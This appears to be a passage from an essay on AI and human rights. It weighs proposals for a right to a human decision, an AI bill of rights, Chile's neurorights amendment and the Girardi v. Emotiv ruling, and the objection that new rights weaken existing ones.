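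A recommendation would count as a decision if people routinely follow it. If an official in the invented city stopped benefits whenever the software advised it, the city could not defend itself by pointing to the official's signature. But authorities could still use AI. Shany thinks effective human oversight would satisfy the right, and so would an accessible appeal to a person who can genuinely reconsider the result.

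The right would have limits. A government could justify automating tax calculations or parking fines on grounds of scale and cost, especially if people could appeal. However, Shany considers the exceptions in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation too generous for a human right. He would give consent less weight, partly because companies can use AI to manipulate people into agreeing. In criminal cases and life-and-death medical decisions, consent would not be enough to let a machine decide alone.

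Shany also proposes a right to human contact in sensitive relationships, such as those between teacher and student, doctor and patient, or welfare officer and claimant. As with decisions, a mix of human and automated service would usually be acceptable.

### Fair procedure and dignity

Shany has two main reasons for wanting this right. The first is fair procedure, because automated decisions may be arbitrary, biased or impossible to explain, and it may be unclear who is responsible for them. This reason becomes weaker if the technology improves. For example, it would apply much less to a welfare office whose software made few mistakes and explained each refusal clearly.

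The second reason, dignity, does not depend on accuracy. Software treats a person as a collection of data and cannot feel empathy for her. Shany argues that people may find it humiliating to be under a machine's authority and to have no meaningful part in decisions about their lives. But some claimants would rather enter their income on a website than explain their poverty to an official, and Shany would generally respect a clear preference for AI if there were suitable safeguards.

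He believes that existing rights only partly protect these interests. Due process may require a human judge in legal proceedings, and the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment may apply when automation humiliates someone. But nobody has yet interpreted that ban as a right to be treated by humans. A bank customer who receives an accurate, well-explained refusal from a machine would struggle to find an existing human right that entitles her to speak to a person.

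### An international AI bill of human rights

The right to a human decision is one of seven that Shany proposes. Shany, in *Is it time to reconsider our human rights*, summarises them for a general audience:

1. Access to safe and reliable AI.
2. Protection of privacy against harmful uses of AI, including mass surveillance.
3. Freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness.
4. Transparency, including an understandable explanation of how AI contributed to a decision.
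5. Protection from manipulation by AI.
6. A human decision and human interaction when important issues are at stake.
7. Accountability for harm, with effective remedies.

Several of these proposed rights build on older ones. Privacy and equality already have their own treaty articles, and the right to accountability resembles the right to an effective remedy. Shany argues for restating them because the existing articles are too general to settle questions such as when a company must test its software for bias. He also sees shortcomings in the newer rules on AI. The EU's regulations protect only people with some connection to the EU, the AI Act consists mostly of technical requirements, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty is too vague to give governments much guidance.

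Shany nevertheless recommends starting with soft law. At four consultations he held with human rights centres, participants broadly agreed that governments were unlikely to conclude a global treaty, and that any treaty they did conclude would be weak. They were only slightly more hopeful about adding protocols to regional human rights treaties. Shany also favours waiting because he thinks elected and representative bodies should help write any text that will eventually bind people.

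His main precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, a non-binding text that became the basis for two binding covenants 18 years later, in 1966. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, another of his examples, have influenced legislation since 2011, but attempts to turn them into a treaty have so far failed.

Other declarations have had little success. *The Emergence of (New) Digital Human Rights*, an academic survey, describes a 2021 campaign by the German writer and lawyer Ferdinand von Schirach to add six rights to the EU Charter, including one that would have required humans to make major decisions. More than 270,000 people supported it, but the EU institutions are not known to have responded directly. In the United States, the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in 2022 that included an opt-out from automated systems. The government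 has since abandoned it.

Even the participants in Shany's consultations disagreed about whether a new bill of rights was essential. Some preferred to build gradually on existing law through court rulings and detailed case studies.

### Vos's warning about human approval

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, doubts that requiring a human decision-maker achieves much. His Oxford lecture *Are rights sufficiently human in the age of the machine?* (2024) places decisions on a spectrum, from calculating a pension to decisions that depend on empathy, such as whether to take a child from its parents or switch off a life-support machine.

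Vos is most concerned about economic pressure. If software can draft a judgment in minutes and a judge would need a week to check it, few people will want to pay or wait for the check once they trust the software. Vos also cites a French administrative judge who observed that officials can satisfy a rule against automated decisions by approving a list prepared by a machine. An official who approves 2,000 decisions in an hour spends less than two seconds on each.

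Vos also doubts that the European Convention on Human Rights would prevent this. Its Article 6 guarantees an independent and impartial tribunal, but developers may one day be able to show that an AI system decides fairly and impartially, and a judge who follows an AI system's advice might still count as independent. He is also unsure whether Article 8, on privacy, would help, even if judges interpreted it as imaginatively as they did in the Swiss climate case.

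He therefore thinks people may need a new foundational right. Requiring their consent would not be enough, because companies would obtain it as routinely as they do for cookies. As a starting point for debate, he suggests a right to "material human consideration of decisions requiring empathy or emotional intelligence". He concedes it would be hard to say which decisions qualify. For instance, a low award of damages may distress an injured pedestrian even if the calculation was purely mechanical.

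Vos has since become more specific about the legal route, saying in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2025) that lawyers should consider whether and how to amend the European Convention. New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026) quotes him as saying that human judges "must be central to final justice decisions affecting people's lives". But he does not want humans to make every decision. A speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026) argues that letting machines decide routine legal questions is far quicker and cheaper, and cites a French recommendation to consider AI for personal injury compensation.

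His warning about routine approval also applies to Shany's proposal, which accepts effective human oversight as a substitute for a human decision. The Dutch regulator ruled against Uber after finding that nobody had reviewed the decisions. It would be much harder to prove that a reviewer had looked at a decision but had no time to think about it.

### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

The American law professor Aziz Huq thinks that campaigners are asking for the wrong thing. Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible justifications for the right:

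- Human decisions might be more accurate across the whole population.
- People have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and in giving their own reasons.
- Machines might fail to give reasons or to treat people as individuals.
- Automated decisions might harm society more widely, for example by shifting power.

Huq concludes that none of these provides a general justification. One difficulty is that people design every machine-learning system and choose its data, so the question is often when humans are involved rather than whether. Rejecting a machine can also lead to worse results. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using software that was highly effective at finding defective water pipes, under pressure from the community. The human decisions that replaced it had a far lower success rate.

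Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would incorporate due process, privacy and equality. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if its predictions match what happens. For example, if 1,000 claimants each have a predicted 20 per cent risk of overpayment, inspectors should find overpayments in about 200 cases.

Huq's proposal would cover cases that a right to a human decision would not. The judge in Houston found that due process might entitle teachers to check their scores, but not to a good measure of teaching. Under Huq's approach, they could have challenged the measure itself. The Dutch students whom the grant agency visited would also have had a stronger claim under Huq's right than under a right to a human decision, because the agency's staff had already made the decisions about them.

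Individual appeals to a human can increase the number of errors. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines wealthy parents appealing against low grades that their children deserved. Suppose software gives 40 of 1,000 students the wrong grade, and 100 students appeal. If reviewers correct 10 wrong grades but also raise 20 that were right, wrong grades increase from 40 to 50. Huq therefore wants reviews to consider the performance of the whole system as well as individual cases.

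Solove and Matsumi (2024) are more sceptical of machines. They object that automated decisions rely too heavily on things that are easy to measure, which can change the nature of the decision. A program assessing teachers might count test results but not the help a teacher gave a grieving child, and good calibration against test results would not reveal the omission. Solove and Matsumi also observe that people often review a program's output badly, so human review is not an easy remedy.

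Huq accepts that machines should not make ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments, and that authorities should not use them where there is nothing suitable to predict, such as a job in which no available measure tracks performance. His position is therefore closer to Vos's than their disagreement about a new right suggests. A violation of Huq's right would be hard to prove, because a claimant cannot tell from her own case whether a system is well calibrated. She would need data about everyone else it had scored, as she would in a discrimination claim.

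### Whether enforcement or interpretation would be enough

Two academics at British universities argue that no new human right is necessary. Abrusci and Mackenzie-Gray Scott, in *AI*, an article published by Brunel University London, point out that data protection, equality and human rights law already cover the harm that automated decisions cause. Negotiating a new right would take time and money, and lawyers might then need decades to work out what it meant. They would instead require three things:

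- impact assessments of automated decisions
- human supervision of the systems
- complaints procedures, with a competent and properly funded body to oversee them.

These measures address real failures, such as the long-undetected bias in the Dutch student checks. The proposal is an argument against a new human right, but it may still require a new ordinary statute where no existing law mandates the measures. Their effect also depends on how well authorities carry them out, since neither human staff nor an early complaint stopped the Dutch profiling.

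Judges could also derive the necessary rights from older ones. *The Emergence of (New) Digital Human Rights* argues that this will be enough in most cases, because courts can extend a right to new circumstances. The right to confidential letters, for example, can cover messages sent over the internet. In *Biancardi v. Italy*, the European Court of Human Rights in effect upheld a "right to be forgotten" against a journalist who had been slow to remove an article about criminal proceedings from search results, although it did not use that name.

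There are similar precedents for algorithmic transparency. Shany cites the EU ruling on Dun & Bradstreet and a 2023 judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in a case against Colombia as support for people's claims to know which of their data an AI system used, and how. The Inter-American Court's judgment shows that such rights are not developed only by European courts.

However, Shany warns against relying too much on interpretation. He thinks judges sometimes stretch older rights too far, which can provoke a political backlash and turn privacy into a "mega-right" with no clear limits. He also questions whether judges and experts have the democratic authority to create so much new law. His own plan has some of the same problem, because he hopes courts will use a soft-law bill of rights to interpret existing treaties.

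Interpreting existing rights has worked best for obtaining information, since a duty to explain a decision follows fairly naturally from a right to challenge it. A right to a human decision is harder to derive. If a person can get a clear explanation and an accurate result from an automated system, a judge would have to rely largely on dignity to grant that person a human decision-maker as well.

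### How Chile protected brain activity

Chile's amendment began as a much more ambitious plan. Senator Guido Girardi worked with Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University who had proposed five "neurorights". *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026) lists them as mental privacy, personal identity and autonomy, free will and self-determination, fair access to technology that enhances the brain, and protection from bias in algorithms and automated decisions.

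None of the five became a separate right. Legislators struggled to define terms such as "mind" and "thoughts", and settled on a more general addition to Article 19 of the constitution. It requires science and technology to serve people and to respect life and physical and mental integrity. It also instructs parliament to regulate their use on people, with special protection for brain activity and information from it. In the final votes, the Senate approved the change 39 to none, and the lower house approved its general principle 143 to none with one abstention. Belisario and colleagues see this near-unanimity as a sign that legislators had not debated the change properly.

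The amendment is a constitutional rule about a particular kind of technology, and judges have applied it to a real product. However, it is not an AI-specific right, and the protection against automated decisions was among the parts dropped.

### Girardi's case against Emotiv

In March 2022 Girardi received Insight, a headset made by the San Francisco company Emotiv that measures the brain's electrical activity. He used the free version of the software, which did not let him export his recordings, and Emotiv stored them on its servers. He complained that this exposed him to hacking, surveillance and uses of his brain data he had not agreed to.

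He asked the Chilean courts to make Emotiv change its privacy policy, stop selling the headset until it did, and delete his data. Emotiv replied that he had expressly accepted its terms and could withdraw his consent at any time. It also argued that data it had anonymised for research were merely statistics, which fell outside Chile's data protection law.

The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected the claim in May 2023. *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre “neuroderechos”* (Pino Pino, 2025) reports that the judges relied on contract and data protection law, found that Girardi had consented at each stage, and considered the risks he described hypothetical. They still gave Emotiv 15 days to delete his data because the company was willing to.

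The Supreme Court of Chile (2023) reversed that ruling on 9 August. It cited the 2021 amendment, which it called a direct mandate of protection, and several international texts on science and human rights. It also cited a 2006 law that requires specific, informed consent for scientific research on people. The court held that anonymising the data did not remove the need for consent, and that a customer did not give consent merely by accepting a product's terms.

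The judges found violations of Article 19, numbers 1 and 4. Number 1 protects physical and mental integrity and now includes the amendment, and number 4 protects privacy. They found no violation of freedom of conscience or the right to property, which Girardi had also invoked. They objected that Emotiv had sold the headset without all the relevant authorisations and without an assessment by the health authority.

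That second objection is surprising, because Chile's public health institute had told the lower court that the headset did not need its permission. But the customs service said it required a certificate and could not find one. The Supreme Court held that the relevant authority must examine such new technology before anyone sells it in Chile.

The judges ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data, and told the health institute and customs service to evaluate the headset and take whatever action the law required. They did not order the company to stop selling the headset or to rewrite its privacy policy. Girardi's lawyer, Moises Sanchez, acknowledged in BusinessLIVE's *Hands off my brainwaves* (2023) that Emotiv could still do business in Chile, but said that neurotechnology companies would have to be more careful. The same report says experts fear that companies will respond by nudging users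 to sign away their brain data, which is close to Vos's objection to relying on consent.

### Whether older rights would have been enough

Most of the ruling had a basis in law that existed before 2021:

| What the Supreme Court did | Could it have done so without the amendment? |
|---|---|
| Ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data | Yes, the lower court had already ordered this |
| Required specific consent for research | Yes, under the 2006 research law |
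| Found violations of privacy and mental integrity | Probably, because both rights are older |
| Sent the headset to the customs service | Yes, because of the missing certificate |
| Required a health assessment before sale | Less certain, because the health institute had said the headset needed no permission |

Belisario and colleagues call the amendment redundant. They argue that the ability to read thoughts threatens the existing right to privacy but does not require a new right, just as a new weapon does not change the right to life. Pino Pino goes further and argues that the dispute, although famous as a neurorights case, was not about neurorights.

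The two Chilean rulings provide some evidence for the other side. The judges who relied on older law dismissed the dangers as hypothetical, while those who began with the amendment found a violation. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* also concludes that the constitutional text mattered. But the Supreme Court relied on the research law as well, and a different panel might have taken the risks more seriously without any amendment. The new text probably made the judges more willing to demand a health assessment, but it was not necessary for the only direct order against Emotiv.

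Chile's Supreme Court could have relied more on data protection law if brain recordings clearly counted as personal data, perhaps in a specially protected category. In *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino (2024) treat this classification as the central question of the case. A precise statutory definition would answer that question more directly than a general constitutional guarantee.

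The amendment called for such a statute, but Chile still has none. A bill introduced in 2020 was still pending when Belisario and colleagues published their article, and they thought it unlikely to move forward. They warn that the bill defines neurotechnology so broadly that it could restrict established treatments such as deep brain stimulation. Critics also fear that the bill would stop patients who cannot give consent from using brain-computer interfaces to communicate. *Chile’s 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* therefore describes the amendment as guidance rather than working regulation. Until parliament passes a law, companies cannot look up which tests a brain headset must pass, and users who object to a headset may have to go to court, as Girardi did.

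## The objection that new rights weaken existing ones

Some lawyers would reject even a well-drafted right to a human decision because they fear rights inflation, in which each new right weakens the others. Shany, who proposes such a right, acknowledges that this fear makes many people in the field reluctant to create new rights. The objection is much older than AI and combines several complaints. There is little evidence for its main factual claim, that new rights reduce respect for old ones, but some of its tests expose real weaknesses in the proposed right.

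### Who objects to what

The British philosopher Maurice Cranston made an early version of this objection in *Human Rights, Real and Supposed* (1967). He thought that a human right had to be universal, practicable and of paramount importance, and that the right to periodic holidays with pay, included in the Universal Declaration of 1948, failed this test. He reasoned that only employees can take paid holidays, many poor countries could not afford them, and going without one is not like being tortured. He denied that they belong in the same category as the right to vote, according to Giving Voice to Hidden Histories' *Cranston's Argument*. Including them, he warned, would push human rights into "the twilight world of utopian aspiration", a phrase quoted in Jens Theilen's *The inflation of human rights* (2021). Risse's *A Right to Work?* (2007) accepts a human right to leisure, though not to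 paid vacations.

James Griffin, another philosopher, objected that people declare human rights without any clear criterion for whether one exists. He thought that people complain about the proliferation of rights only because they suspect that some of them are not true rights. His objection is therefore about whether each declared right exists, regardless of how many there are.

The international lawyer Philip Alston was more worried about procedure. Campaigners and UN bodies had proposed rights to tourism, sleep and disarmament, among others, when Alston (1984) called for quality control in *Conjuring Up New Human Rights*. He feared for the authority of the UN General Assembly, whose endorsement in practice turned a claim into an international human right. Governments that vote on new rights too often, he suggested, become blasé and may support one just to please an ally. He doubted that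 tests like Cranston's would help, because the UN is a political body and does not select rights by philosophical argument.

Hurst Hannum, an American law professor, sees lost credibility as the danger of adding new rights. He wrote that human rights were close to becoming "a victim of their own success", and that many advocates confuse their own social agendas with internationally recognised rights. Jimoh, in *The Status of “New Rights” Before the African Human Rights Commission* (2024), counts Hannum among the milder critics because he objects mainly to proclaiming norms without meaningful agreement in every region.

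Mchangama and Verdirame (2013) argue in *When Defending Liberty, Less Is More* that repressive governments promote vague new rights, such as a right to international solidarity, to divert attention from censorship and torture.

### What the argument assumes

Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. The number of claims that institutions recognise as human rights is growing.
2. This growth reduces the attention, money or respect that each right receives.
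3. Governments therefore comply less with the older rights.
4. The new rights do not do enough good to make up for the loss.

The first three are empirical, but the fourth also requires a judgement about which rights matter most. Whether a right is true or false, in Cranston's and Griffin's sense, is a separate philosophical question, because a false right might do no harm and a true one might still use up scarce money.

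Even the first premise depends on what one counts. Mchangama and Verdirame found 64 human rights agreements under the UN and the Council of Europe. A country that ratified all of them would have to comply with 1,377 provisions, some of which may be technical. Jimoh counts more than fifty proposed rights awaiting recognition, but only two that the General Assembly recognised between 2010 and 2022: water and sanitation, and a healthy environment.

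The second premise is most plausible where institutions have a fixed budget. Suppose a committee can decide 100 complaints a year and receives exactly 100, and a new right then brings in 25 more. If the committee treats all complaints alike and gets no extra staff, it will decide only 80 of the older kind each year, and the other 20 will wait. The Human Rights Committee already has complaints that have been waiting for years, so a new right could cause real delays. But those delays would result from the limited budget, and governments could avoid them by paying for more staff.

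It is harder to see why respect for rights would run out in the same way. Printing money makes each banknote worth less because banknotes are interchangeable, which rights are not. A judge hearing a torture case has no reason to be more lenient because the UN has declared a right to tourism.

### Whether older rights have suffered

The third premise matters most, and the evidence for it is thin. Mchangama and Verdirame cite figures from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedom, showing that respect for basic civil and political rights had fallen for seven years in a row. They also say that human rights agreements had been multiplying for several decades. But freedom was spreading for much of that time, especially around the end of the Cold War. They conclude that respect for human rights "would likely be stronger" if the law had kept to a narrower list,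 but they do not compare countries or periods in a way that could test this.

Their evidence that new rights give cover to repressive governments is more specific. In June 2013 Cuba sponsored a resolution on international solidarity in the UN Human Rights Council, which passed by 32 votes to 15. Freedom House rated only ten of the 32 supporters "free", but all of the opponents except Moldova. The vote shows which governments support such rights, but not that any of them escaped criticism by doing so. In 2007 Cuba had also persuaded a majority to abolish the post of the UN monitor of Cuba's human rights record. That benefited a repressive government, but Cuba could have won those votes through ordinary alliances, without any new rights.

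The political scientist Erik Voeten, replying in Washington Monthly (2013), doubted that the Council gives dictators much cover, and pointed to some evidence that even highly political shaming can have an effect. Mchangama and Verdirame had argued that the European Court of Human Rights had lost credibility in Britain partly because it invented new rights. Voeten answered that Britain's quarrel with the court was over voting and torture, which are hardly new subjects for human rights law. He added that the 1948 Declaration includes rights to leisure and to enjoy the arts, so there was never a short, agreed list to return to. But he accepted that nobody fully understood how the growth in treaties affects the rights many people consider most important.

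OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights "inflation"* calls the critics' arguments serious but unproved, and suggests that expansion has made human rights more popular by attracting new groups. It cites the women's movement, which campaigned at a 1993 UN conference in Vienna under the slogan "Women's rights are human rights". Greater popularity does not prove better compliance either. A fair test would compare how torture or censorship changed in countries that adopted a new right and in similar countries that did not.

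### Theilen's criticism of the metaphor

Theilen argues that the inflation objection suffers from a "formal emptiness" because the belief that there are too many human rights is not a reason to drop any particular one. Cranston used three tests, and the writer Michael Ignatieff would keep only what is strictly necessary for any life at all. Both approaches need a theory of which rights are genuine, and that theory cannot be derived from the worry about numbers.

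It is also unclear what counts as a new right. People who live near an airport can demand a "right to sleep well" or complain that night flights violate their right to private life. The first claim sounds like rights inflation and the second like an ordinary lawsuit, though both could lead to the same ban on flights.

Theilen adds that critics tend to attack the same rights. Cranston attacked welfare rights, Ignatieff's core consists of civil and political rights, and the economist Friedrich Hayek thought that proclaiming social and economic rights would destroy respect for rights in general. Theilen concludes that the objection protects the status quo, and that rights claims that sound outlandish should instead prompt people to ask why things are as they are.

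Theilen's criticism succeeds against anyone who uses the word "inflation" in place of an argument, but it does not show that new rights never dilute existing ones. An objection can serve conservative ends and still be correct. Theilen also leaves room for other objections to new rights, such as that the language of rights does not suit a particular problem. Huq's case against a right to a human decision is of this kind, because it does not depend on how many other new rights are created.

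### Data protection and privacy

The history of derived rights offers some evidence against the claim that new rights weaken existing ones. German judges derived a right to informational self-determination in 1983, and in 2000 the EU Charter gave data protection its own article, next to the one on privacy. The right to privacy did not fade afterward. EU judges applied both articles to the screening of air passengers, and the European Court of Human Rights, whose Convention has no separate article on data protection, has continued to extend the right to privacy. Data protection also brought regulators and rights of access that made privacy easier to enforce.

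Other new rights may not succeed as data protection did, because it had detailed statutes and well-funded authorities behind it, which a bare declaration would lack. A derived right can also limit an older one. In *Biancardi v. Italy*, the right to be forgotten prevailed over a journalist's freedom of expression. But judges would have had to resolve that conflict between two interests even if the list of rights had been very short.

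Deriving new rights from existing ones also seems to restrain courts. According to Jimoh, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights derived rights to food and to water from existing articles of the African Charter, but neither it nor the African Court has tried to recognise a right with no basis in an older one.

### The UN's five criteria

Two years after Alston's article, the General Assembly set out guidelines for new human rights instruments in Resolution 41/120. UN General Assembly's *Setting international standards in the field of human rights* (1986) asks governments to give priority to implementing existing standards. It says that new instruments should:

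- be consistent with existing human rights law
- be of fundamental character and derive from the dignity and worth of the human person
- be precise enough to create identifiable and practicable rights and obligations
- provide, where appropriate, realistic and effective machinery for implementation, including reporting
- attract broad international support.

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, and the text only "invites" governments to bear the guidelines in mind. *Quality Control of the Right to a Healthy Environment* (2018) points out that Alston had asked for a procedure and received a list of standards, so no one is responsible for checking whether a proposal meets them. In the same session the Assembly declared a right to development, which Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues describe in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) as historically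 more contested than cultural rights. The criteria are still useful for testing a particular proposed right, which is easier to assess than a general worry about too many rights.

### Testing a right to a human decision

Suppose a treaty gave everyone the right to have a person make any decision that significantly affects them, or genuinely reconsider it if it was automated. Shany proposes something close to this.

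Such a right would be consistent with existing law in most situations, since it supports due process and does not weaken privacy or equality. Medicine is the most likely exception. Shany notes that patients might claim access to AI under their right to the highest attainable standard of health. If a program missed five tumours in 1,000 scans and doctors who could overrule it missed eight, a rule that a doctor must always decide would harm three patients. A right to ask for a review would avoid this problem, because a patient could decline it. But Shany would not let consent alone justify a machine's decision in matters of life and death, so the two rights could conflict in those cases. Shany (2023) also argues in *Digital Rights and the Outer Limits of International Human Rights Law* that the existing framework is changing, partly because of digital rights, so what counts as consistent with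 it will change too. The proposal is consistent with existing rights provided that it requires human review only where review does not make the outcome worse for the person it is meant to protect.

Whether the right to a human decision is fundamental depends on what is being decided. Imprisoning someone, refusing asylum or taking a child from its parents plausibly engages human dignity, even if the software making the decision is accurate. The Austrian customer whom a phone company refused a €10-a-month contract deserved an explanation, but it is hard to argue that her dignity required a human to refuse her. Cranston's test of paramount importance would also support the right for a short list of grave decisions, but not as a general rule for credit, shopping and subscriptions.

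A bigger problem is that the proposed rights are imprecise. Von Schirach's campaign for new EU rights proposed that "major decisions must be taken by a human being", wording that *The Emergence of (New) Digital Human Rights* considers too imprecise for direct legal use. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI Bill of Human rights*, which presents Shany's plan, refers to interacting with humans "when it matters". Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation is far more detailed, yet the EU's highest court still had to establish that a credit score can count as a decision. Defenders of new rights can fairly reply that "private life" was no clearer in 1950, and that judges made it precise case by case. But governments adopted these criteria to avoid repeating that process with every new right.

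Better drafting could help. A treaty might provide that anyone refused asylum, benefits or release from prison on the basis of a software result may submit new evidence to an official with the power to change the outcome. A judge could apply that rule, so although the right is too imprecise as campaigners now word it, other wordings could be precise enough.

Implementation is also doubtful. Governments could report to a treaty body how many people asked for a review, how long reviewers spent on each case and how many decisions they reversed. But these figures might not reveal the routine approval that Vos warns about. An international committee would have no realistic way to detect it, and no power over the companies that make many of these decisions. National regulators can inspect a company's records, as the Dutch authority did with Uber. The right could therefore work where such regulators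 exist, but nobody has yet designed an effective way to implement it internationally.

A right to a human decision also lacks broad support. Governments agree on general aims much more easily than on an enforceable right. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems* (2025) lists several recent texts on AI that governments have agreed, including a General Assembly resolution on safe and trustworthy systems and the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. But governments negotiating the Council of Europe's AI treaty removed a right to human review from the draft. Britain has since relaxed its rule on automated decisions, and the EU is considering changes to its own. By contrast, 161 countries voted for the right to a healthy environment in 2022, with none against and eight abstentions. Jimoh notes that the resolution described that right as already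 recognised by the vast majority of states. A right to a human decision has no comparable base in national law.

The right satisfies the first criterion with one reservation and the second only for grave decisions. It fails the third as worded and does not yet meet the fourth or fifth. Lawyers can fix the wording, but support would have to come from countries that try the rule at home and find that it works. Shany's preference for soft law fits that result, although a declaration as vague as the present proposals would still fail on precision.

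### A right to an explanation does better

A right to an explanation of an automated decision meets the same criteria more easily. It is consistent with due process, and it is fundamental because people need an explanation to contest a decision. EU judges defined its content fairly precisely in the Dun & Bradstreet case. It is also easier to implement, because a judge can read an explanation and assess whether it is adequate, but cannot observe how carefully an official thought.

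Support for the right is wider but still incomplete. Courts in the EU, Greece and the Americas have recognised versions of it, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty contains a weaker duty to inform people. But few governments have ratified that treaty, and disagreement over trade secrets continues.

The right scores well on the criteria partly because judges have already derived much of it from older law. The criteria favour claims close to existing rights, which are often the ones that least need a new text. This is a sensible way to avoid duplication, but it also supports Theilen's suspicion that quality control works against anyone asking for something substantially different. A right to a human decision, for example, may score badly partly because it is new.

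### New rights, new treaties and ordinary statutes

The inflation objection applies most directly to a new human right, because only a new right adds to the list. It also applies to some rights derived from existing ones. Mchangama and Verdirame accuse the European Court of Human Rights of "interpretive overreach", and Theilen observes that any expansive reading of an old right can attract the same complaint. People who oppose AI-specific rights because of inflation therefore cannot simply ask judges to keep expanding the right to privacy instead.

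A new treaty need not add any rights. The Council of Europe's AI treaty says it is not intended to create any, so Cranston and Griffin would have little to object to. But it still adds to a collection of texts that, according to Mchangama and Verdirame, has "all the accessibility of a tax code", and it creates another body to which governments must report. A government could also ratify the treaty without changing anything and present ratification as progress. Resolution 41/120 covers treaties as well as rights, and the AI treaty would have difficulty meeting its requirement for precise obligations.

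The objection mostly does not apply to ordinary statutes. A parliament can require police to test facial recognition for bias without claiming that bias testing is a human right, and the next parliament can change the rule if it proves useless. The exception is a law that gives an ordinary entitlement the status of a fundamental right. National Review (2012) criticises the EU Charter for protecting "the right to free placement services", meaning help with finding a job, alongside basic freedoms.

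Statutes are also a better place for technical detail. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whom Theilen cites, complains that human rights treaties fail to separate rights from the administrative instructions for carrying them out. A maximum error rate for face-matching software is such an instruction, and it may need revising whenever the software changes.
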